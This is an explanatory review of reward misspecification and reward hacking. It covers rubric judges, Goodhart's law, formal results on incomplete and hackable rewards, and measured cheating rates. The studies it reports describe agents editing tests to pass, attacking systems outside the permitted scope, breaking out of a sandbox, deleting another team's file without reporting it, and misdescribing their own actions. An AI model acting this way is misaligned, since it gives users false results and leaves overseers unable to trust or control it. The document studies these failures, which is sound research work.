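Developers can also replace the annotators with a language model. Dragan recalls worrying, almost a decade earlier, that a robot told to clean a room would not recognize that it should spare a house of cards. Today's language models can recognize this, so developers could ask them what people want. Dragan considers this promising but points out that the answers can depend on the wording of the question. When asked for a yes or no with an explanation, one model rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it approved the plan when asked only for a yes or no.

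In many tasks without a single correct answer, an AI judge checks each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. The reward is the share of the available points that the response earns. If a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for recommending a doctor, a response that only names the cause and recommends a doctor earns 0.7. Scoring each criterion separately makes the reward easier to inspect than a single overall score. But the rubric can be wrong or incomplete, and the judge can apply it badly.

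In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics written by language models. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The supplied documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients, so the honest response was that nobody could calculate the probability. But a model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", reasoning that there were no trials. A response that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest response scored 36.

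The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such unanswerable tasks, and another model tried to exploit each rubric. A dishonest response scored at least as well as the honest one in 8 to 26 percent of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. These figures also depend heavily on the AI checker that decides which responses are dishonest. Three versions of the checker gave rates of 33, 76 and 67 percent for the same 45 rubrics and responses, chosen from the harder tasks. Rubrics that followed the researchers' own account of an honest response were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so sound rubrics are possible for them.

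Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the judge's errors separately from the rubric's. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge, and compared each judge with a panel of three stronger models. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 percent of the medical criteria and the strong judge 4.8 percent, according to the panel's majority verdict.

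Those rates understate the effect on training, because training reinforces whatever earns credit. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn points and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistake less often.

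*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. Ignoring random rubric criteria at each training step narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and a stronger judge's. It also raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another.

The effect of a flawed reward is easier to trace when the flaw is known. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to an AI judge's score when a response contained an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. With a bonus for self-praise, the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.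 Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good responses. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the model produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. If so, it might have discovered the bonus with longer training.

A more accurate judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the strong judge, then asked the panel to compare it with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses were more complete (up 1.07) but less concise (down 2.91), less relevant (down 1.10) and less accurate (down 0.85). The panel's language models may share blind spots, although they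 agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the rubrics is the cause, though they have not tested this by changing the rubrics. About 90 percent of the points rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a response should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder imbalance, with 76 percent of the points for including something.

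## How optimization turns a small gap into a large loss

A reward can match people's judgment in nearly every case and still lead to disaster when a system maximizes it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting | Value to the operators | Value to the agent |
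|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four settings correctly, but it chooses the setting it values most, which is the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and an agent could agree with its operators on 99.9 percent of them and still choose the one it was wrong about. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this because the agent chooses only the setting it values most, and a large overestimate makes a setting more likely to be chosen.

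This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The usual wording today is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

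- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the score, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship breaks down, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure.
- *Causal*: raising the score does not raise what used to go with it, as when a model pads its answers because good answers tend to be long.
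- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims exploits the measure, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019) and the one about long answers from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Several of these effects often occur together, but some do much more harm than others.

### When selection only disappoints

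Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional effect by treating each option's score as its true value plus a random error. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that one option scores 4. True value accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average it also accounts for half of this score:

expected true value = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2.

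An option that scores 4 will disappoint anyone who expected a true value of 4, but it is still a better choice than one that scores 3, whose expected true value is 1.5.

Searching through more options also keeps increasing the true value of the one chosen. If a system generates 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest score, that option will score about 4.6 on average and have a true value of about 2.3. With a million options, the figures rise to about 6.9 and 3.4, and the gap between them widens. With a perfect measure, the system would have picked an option worth about 3.2 from the original 1,000, so the measurement error lowers the true value by roughly 0.9.

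*Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected error. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. An option that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected true value of 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

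These reassuring results depend on the shape of the error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the highest scores can correspond to lower true value.

### When a higher score uses up something else

The damage can be much worse if a system raises its score by taking resources from something the score omits. Suppose an AI research assistant has ten hours to write a report. It spends x hours searching for material and y hours checking it, and the report is worth √x + √y, so each extra hour of searching or checking adds less than the one before. The best plan is five hours of each, worth 2√5 ≈ 4.47. The specified reward counts only the hours of searching.

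| Hours searching | Hours checking | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the assistant has five hours to spare, so it can search for longer without checking less. The reward and the true value therefore rise together between the first and second rows, and anyone who compared them only over that range would conclude that the reward was a good one. After that, each extra hour of searching leaves one less hour for checking. Maximizing the reward lowers the true value to 3.16, compared with 4.47 for the best plan.

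Most of the decline comes from the tenth hour of searching. Going from six hours to nine loses 0.45, but going from nine to ten loses 0.84, because the tenth hour adds only 0.16 and replaces the last hour of checking, which was worth 1.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the same pattern geometrically. A policy that moves toward higher specified reward may also gain true reward until it reaches the boundary of what is possible. It then has to change direction to keep raising the specified reward, and each change may start to lower the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe but a sufficiently constrained one improves on current performance.

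### How low the true value can go

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) generalizes the problem to a world with any number of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but increasing it uses limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum level. The specified reward includes only some of the attributes, and the system gradually changes the world until that reward is as high as possible.

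Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Suppose the true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. In their own simulation, the system eventually made things worse than at the start whichever two attributes the reward included.

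"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the reward.

The size of the loss therefore depends on how low the missing attributes can go. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which people value happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. The table shows what happens if the reward counts only happiness. Neth sets the lowest possible level of beauty at 0, and the other rows let it fall further.

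| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

From the first row to the last, the system gives up 100 units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness. The reward does not include beauty, so any gain in happiness increases it, no matter how much beauty is lost.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which such losses have no limit, which is that for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach that level form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete reward can bring the true value below any given level, as long as some attribute the reward omits can fall far enough. They also prove that if the condition fails,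 some incomplete reward can be maximized without this kind of loss.

The condition holds, for example, if the true value and the budget used are each sums over separate attributes, each unit of increase in an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the budget, and the benefit per unit of budget falls towards zero as the attribute increases. It fails if trading one attribute for another stays worthwhile no matter how much has already been traded. In Neth's example, the true value is x + 2y and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. One unit of y is always worth two of x, so a reward that counts only y leads to the best state.

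Neth considers the compactness condition too weak to establish that maximizing the reward will make anything worse in practice, because the missing attributes may be unable to fall far enough. Neth also considers it too strong, because it rules out any true value with a lower limit. The research assistant's report, for example, can never be worth less than zero, yet it loses much of its value when the assistant stops checking.

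Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the reward is currently above its lowest level, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the current state. A system that settles at the highest reward must then leave people worse off than they are now. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers its members publish. If papers of no significance would be worse than the department's current output, no matter how many there were, maximizing the number of papers must leave the department worse off than it is now.

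Whether the condition holds can depend on the starting point. Without checking, the research assistant's report is worth at most 3.16. That is less than the 4.00 it is worth with one hour of searching and nine of checking, but more than the 3.00 it is worth with one hour of searching and four of checking. Neither Neth's result nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts how soon the decline begins, because both concern only where optimization ends.

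### Rewards that mention everything

Neth also objects that a reward can be flawed without leaving out any attributes. It might include them all in too simple a formula, or measure something merely correlated with what people want.

For example, the research assistant's reward could be 2x + y, which counts both searching and checking. An hour of searching always earns more than an hour of checking, so the assistant spends all ten hours searching, and the report is worth 3.16, just as if the reward had ignored checking. If the reward is 3√x + √y instead, the assistant spends nine hours searching and one hour checking, and the report is worth 4.00. This reward overstates the relative importance of searching by even more, but it reflects that each additional hour of searching is worth less than the last.

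Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this result for worlds in which every attribute has upper and lower limits. For each state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, there is a reward that rises with every attribute and is highest in that state. In their example, an AI system manages a restaurant, and its reward increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The system might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

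Including every attribute guarantees that the system will not waste resources that could increase one attribute without reducing the others. But designers also have to specify how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another, which may depend on how much of each there already is. Cross and colleagues show that harmful rewards of this kind exist, but they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

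### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing any attribute that the reward omits. If the reward correctly measures the value of the remaining attributes under that restriction, any increase in reward is an equal increase in true value. A research assistant that starts with one hour of searching and four of checking would keep the four hours of checking and use its spare time to increase searching from one hour to six. The report would then be worth 4.45, almost as much as the best possible report.

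But if the assistant starts with one hour of searching and nine of checking, it has no spare time, so it cannot improve the report. This remedy also requires the system to refer to the full state of the world, including things nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard.

The other remedy is for people to update the reward repeatedly. Updates alone don't guarantee an improvement, because a system could greatly reduce an attribute missing from the reward, for a tiny gain in reward, before anyone reviews it. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces a missing attribute only when this frees resources for an attribute in the reward. They prove that small enough changes will then increase the true value if, at each review, people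 base the reward on the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resources.

An assistant that starts with one hour of searching and nine of checking should search more, so its owner rewards searching. If she reviews its plan each time it shifts an hour from checking to searching, she can stop it at five hours of each, where a little more of either would add the same value. If she waits until it has shifted all nine hours, the report's value will have fallen from 4.00 under the original plan to 3.16. This remedy therefore works better when people review the system often relative to how fast it optimizes.

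The two remedies work better together. At each review, people can reward only the attributes that yield the most and the least per unit of resources, while the system keeps everything else fixed. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, repeating this eventually leads to the best possible state.

Neth doubts that people could do this in practice. At every review, they would have to know how much each attribute matters and be able to measure any attribute that might enter the reward. If they could do that, they would have little need for an incomplete reward. Neth suggests stopping the system when true value starts to fall, which requires people to know only whether it is rising or falling. Even this can be difficult, because changes in value may be delayed or have other causes.

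### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues ask when a specified reward is safe whatever route optimization takes. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

V_spec(π) > V_spec(π′) but V_true(π) < V_true(π′),

where V_spec and V_true are a policy's values by the specified and the true reward. Moving from π′ to π would then raise the specified reward and lower the true one. A tie does not count, so a specified reward may ignore a distinction that the true reward makes.

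Two kinds of reward are unhackable but not very interesting. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same value, and an *equivalent* reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The designer wants something in between, a simpler reward that never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Such rewards sometimes exist, as Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example shows. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A specified reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable. But a reward of 1 for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning only the other two rooms, 1 compared with 0, although the other two rooms are truly worth 2.

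Now suppose that the robot can also act randomly. One policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans the other rooms, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The reward for the attic and bedroom gives these policies average values of 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1. The reward is now hackable because it ranks the worse policy higher, although it was safe when the robot was limited to deterministic policies.

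Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the designer has to consider every *stochastic* policy, meaning every policy that may choose its actions by chance. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes in the policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows.

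Suppose the specified reward is 1 for cleaning the bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, while their true values are 1 and 1.1. Raising the probability of cleaning the bedroom by 10.5 percentage points and lowering that of cleaning the kitchen by 10 increases the specified reward by 0.005 and reduces the true reward by 0.005. Such a change is possible whenever the two rewards disagree about how much one thing is worth in terms of another. If they agree on all these exchange rates, they rank policies in the same order.

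*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem by comparing the directions in which the two values rise fastest. It also proves a similar result for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. Such an agent may prefer the worse of two policies even when its reward is correct.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds for the set of policies whose value is within a given distance of the best possible, and for the set of policies that nearly always take one particular action in each situation. It holds because both sets allow small changes in the probabilities of actions.

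The result changes if the designer can limit the system to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. If the true reward gradually changes into its opposite, any two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. At the first tie, the new reward has lost a distinction without reversing one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the policies cannot all be mixtures of the same two patterns of behaviour. If they are, any nontrivial reward ranks them by how much of one pattern they contain, so two such rewards must give either the same order or the reverse order.

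This theorem guarantees only that some safe simplification exists, and the designer may not choose it, as the reward for the attic alone shows. The theorem also does not directly cover language models, which pick words at random according to probabilities that training can adjust by very small amounts.

Hackability is a very strict test because it counts a loss of 0.005 the same as a train crash. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict, partly because it treats both rewards alike. A policy that solves climate change instead of washing the dishes would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but a robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Marklund and colleagues add that we can't tell from a reward being hackable whether the trained policy will be helpful, harmful or catastrophic.

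*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that *Correlated Proxies* uses a less strict definition of reward hacking, which compares an agent with a base policy. This definition ignores tiny reversals that do not affect the final outcome, but it gives no assurance about intermediate policies during training.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable relative to people's broader values. They therefore recommend limiting which policies a system can choose or how hard it optimizes, or using methods that do not maximize a reward.

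## How often trained systems exploit the gap

Nearly every reward is hackable in principle, but we can't infer from this how often trained systems hack their rewards. That frequency is easiest to measure in simulation, where researchers can write down both the specified and the true reward and compare them.

### Larger agents and lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting a city's COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks and sorted them into three types. They then enlarged the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task, and measured how the true reward changed.

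| Type of fault | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right aims with the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept: a different quantity stands in for the aim | Average speed instead of average journey time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope: the reward covers too small an area or period | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

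Larger networks earned more of the specified reward, but for five of the nine specified rewards they earned less of the true reward. Nine rewards are too few to establish which type of fault is most dangerous.

In one of the sudden cases, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, because stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose there are ten cars and the agent drives one. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, it never reaches its destination, but the other nine travel at 25 and the average rises to 22.5.

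Pan and colleagues call such a jump a *phase transition*. Tests on smaller networks give developers little warning of one. The researchers tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted, smaller network. On at least one task, each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

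Longer training and finer control over actions also increased optimization pressure. When the specified reward in Riverraid put too little weight on smooth flying, both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell with longer training. Larger networks did not lower it. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the specified reward stayed about the same.

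The faulty rewards were not obviously bad, since in most cases they were positively correlated with the true rewards across runs, even after training. Whether some of the results were failures also depends on whose wishes count. In the diabetes simulation, the specified reward was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might have preferred the lower risk.

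### Where true reward peaks

Nobody can write down the true reward for a language model's answers, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human judgment. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

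They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest specified reward. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

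Here α mostly reflects the early gains and β the later damage, and both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gains have disappeared. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) by the same calculation.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. It uses the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

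| Answers generated (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The simplest kind of random error would have kept the gold score rising, so the researchers attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward models' training data.

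Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. In contrast to Pan and colleagues' results, a larger policy did not make the gold score fall sooner. The gold scores for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers tested only those two sizes.

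One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" According to the small reward model, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would probably prefer the sponge, which illustrates the study's main limitation. It measures the gap between two reward models but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

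### Tasks that agents can pass only by cheating

These experiments show how true reward changes under optimization, but not how often a finished language model will exploit a loophole in its work. Researchers studying this usually have to judge case by case whether an agent cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this by making honest success impossible. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. If the description implied that a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

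OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks based on large software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted one another. It passed only 2.9 percent of short, self-contained programming tasks with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently.

How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, but only 1 percent of the time under the strictest instructions. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under those instructions. Part of the difference may come from interpretation, since an agent told to pass every test has some reason to think the user wants it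 to do so.

On the larger projects, a looser prompt made less difference, raising GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 percent. Giving GPT-5 an explicit option to hand the task back to a person lowered the rate from 54 to 9 percent. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

GPT-5's 76 percent cheating rate comes from tasks that could not be passed honestly, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks. The test tasks are less artificial than they sound, because many real coding tasks also have tests that reject correct solutions.

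Other benchmarks use tasks with tempting shortcuts. Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one 13.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model with different post-training, took shortcuts substantially less often than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to realistic computer tasks, designed so that a program can detect their use. This avoids relying on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be wrong.

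### Rates in current models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, looks for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills. In each test, a model must find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the permitted target, or probed the testing software for the answer.

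AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suggests that the details of training matter more. That differs from Pan and colleagues' results, but they varied the size of similar agents trained on the same reward, whereas AISI compared finished products from different developers. AISI's figures are lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some. Asking the tested models did not solve this problem, because they did not reliably report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

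One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. A model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

The broadest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It covers 20 models and defines the reward-hacking rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

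| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

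Gray Swan counts cases in which an agent tampers with a scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide different patterns. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A user whose work resembles the one bad scenario would see cheating much more often with the first model.

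Other tests can give very different rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the evaluation organization METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. The survey also cites a review by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, in which an AI auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful fixes came from looking up a known solution. Programmers routinely look things up, so whether this counts as cheating depends on what the model's instructions allowed.

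OpenAI's low rates do not hold in every setting either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took forbidden actions in simulated security tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI tested an earlier version than the one at the top of Gray Swan's table, and ran it without the filters that normally block such actions.

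User complaints provide evidence from outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to calculate how often reward hacking happens. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

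### Agents that see others cheat

Most of these tests involve one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents learned that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and 33 percent of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

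Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat later on a new problem with no teammates' work on display, where 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

How often an agent cheats when it works alone may be a poor predictor of how it behaves in a team. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

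### From exploiting a reward to seeking it

Learning to exploit a reward can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about possible hacks so that it could find them, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used in production training. As the model began to hack successfully, it also scored worse on all six of their tests for other misbehaviour, which included sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. Those scores did not get worse in a comparison run that penalized hacking in the same environments, so the coding work itself was not the cause.

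Anthropic published further research on reward-seeking in August 2026. Faisal reports that in this research, too, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

*Reward-seeking* means pursuing whatever the grader will score highly instead of the task the grader is supposed to measure. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that pursues the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study with OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. The researchers train the model on invented documents that say the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want.

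Suppose users want short answers but, according to the documents, the grader prefers long ones. A model that puts its users' preferences first should keep its answers short, whereas a reward-seeking model should start writing longer ones. The researchers measured how often the model followed the grader's preferences and how often it followed the users'.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. According to Apollo Research's summary, production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. A model could become more reward-seeking even while training on accurate rewards, and do harm only later, when it encounters a reward with a gap.

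Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that reasoning about being in a test can make a model's behaviour hard to interpret. A model might correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and then follow a dangerous instruction. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused training, what the model wrote while reasoning this way was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

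### What a low rate leaves open

How often an agent exploits gaps in its reward depends on how many gaps there are, what share of them it finds, and what share of those it exploits. Suppose one developer's tests are faulty in 300 out of 1,000 tasks, and its agent notices half of the faults and exploits a tenth of those. Another developer's tests are faulty in only 30 out of 1,000 tasks, but its agent notices half of the faults and exploits all of those. Both agents cheat on 15 tasks, a rate of 1.5 percent, although the first developer's reward is wrong ten times as often. If both agents found and exploited every fault, the first would cheat on 300 tasks and the second on 30.

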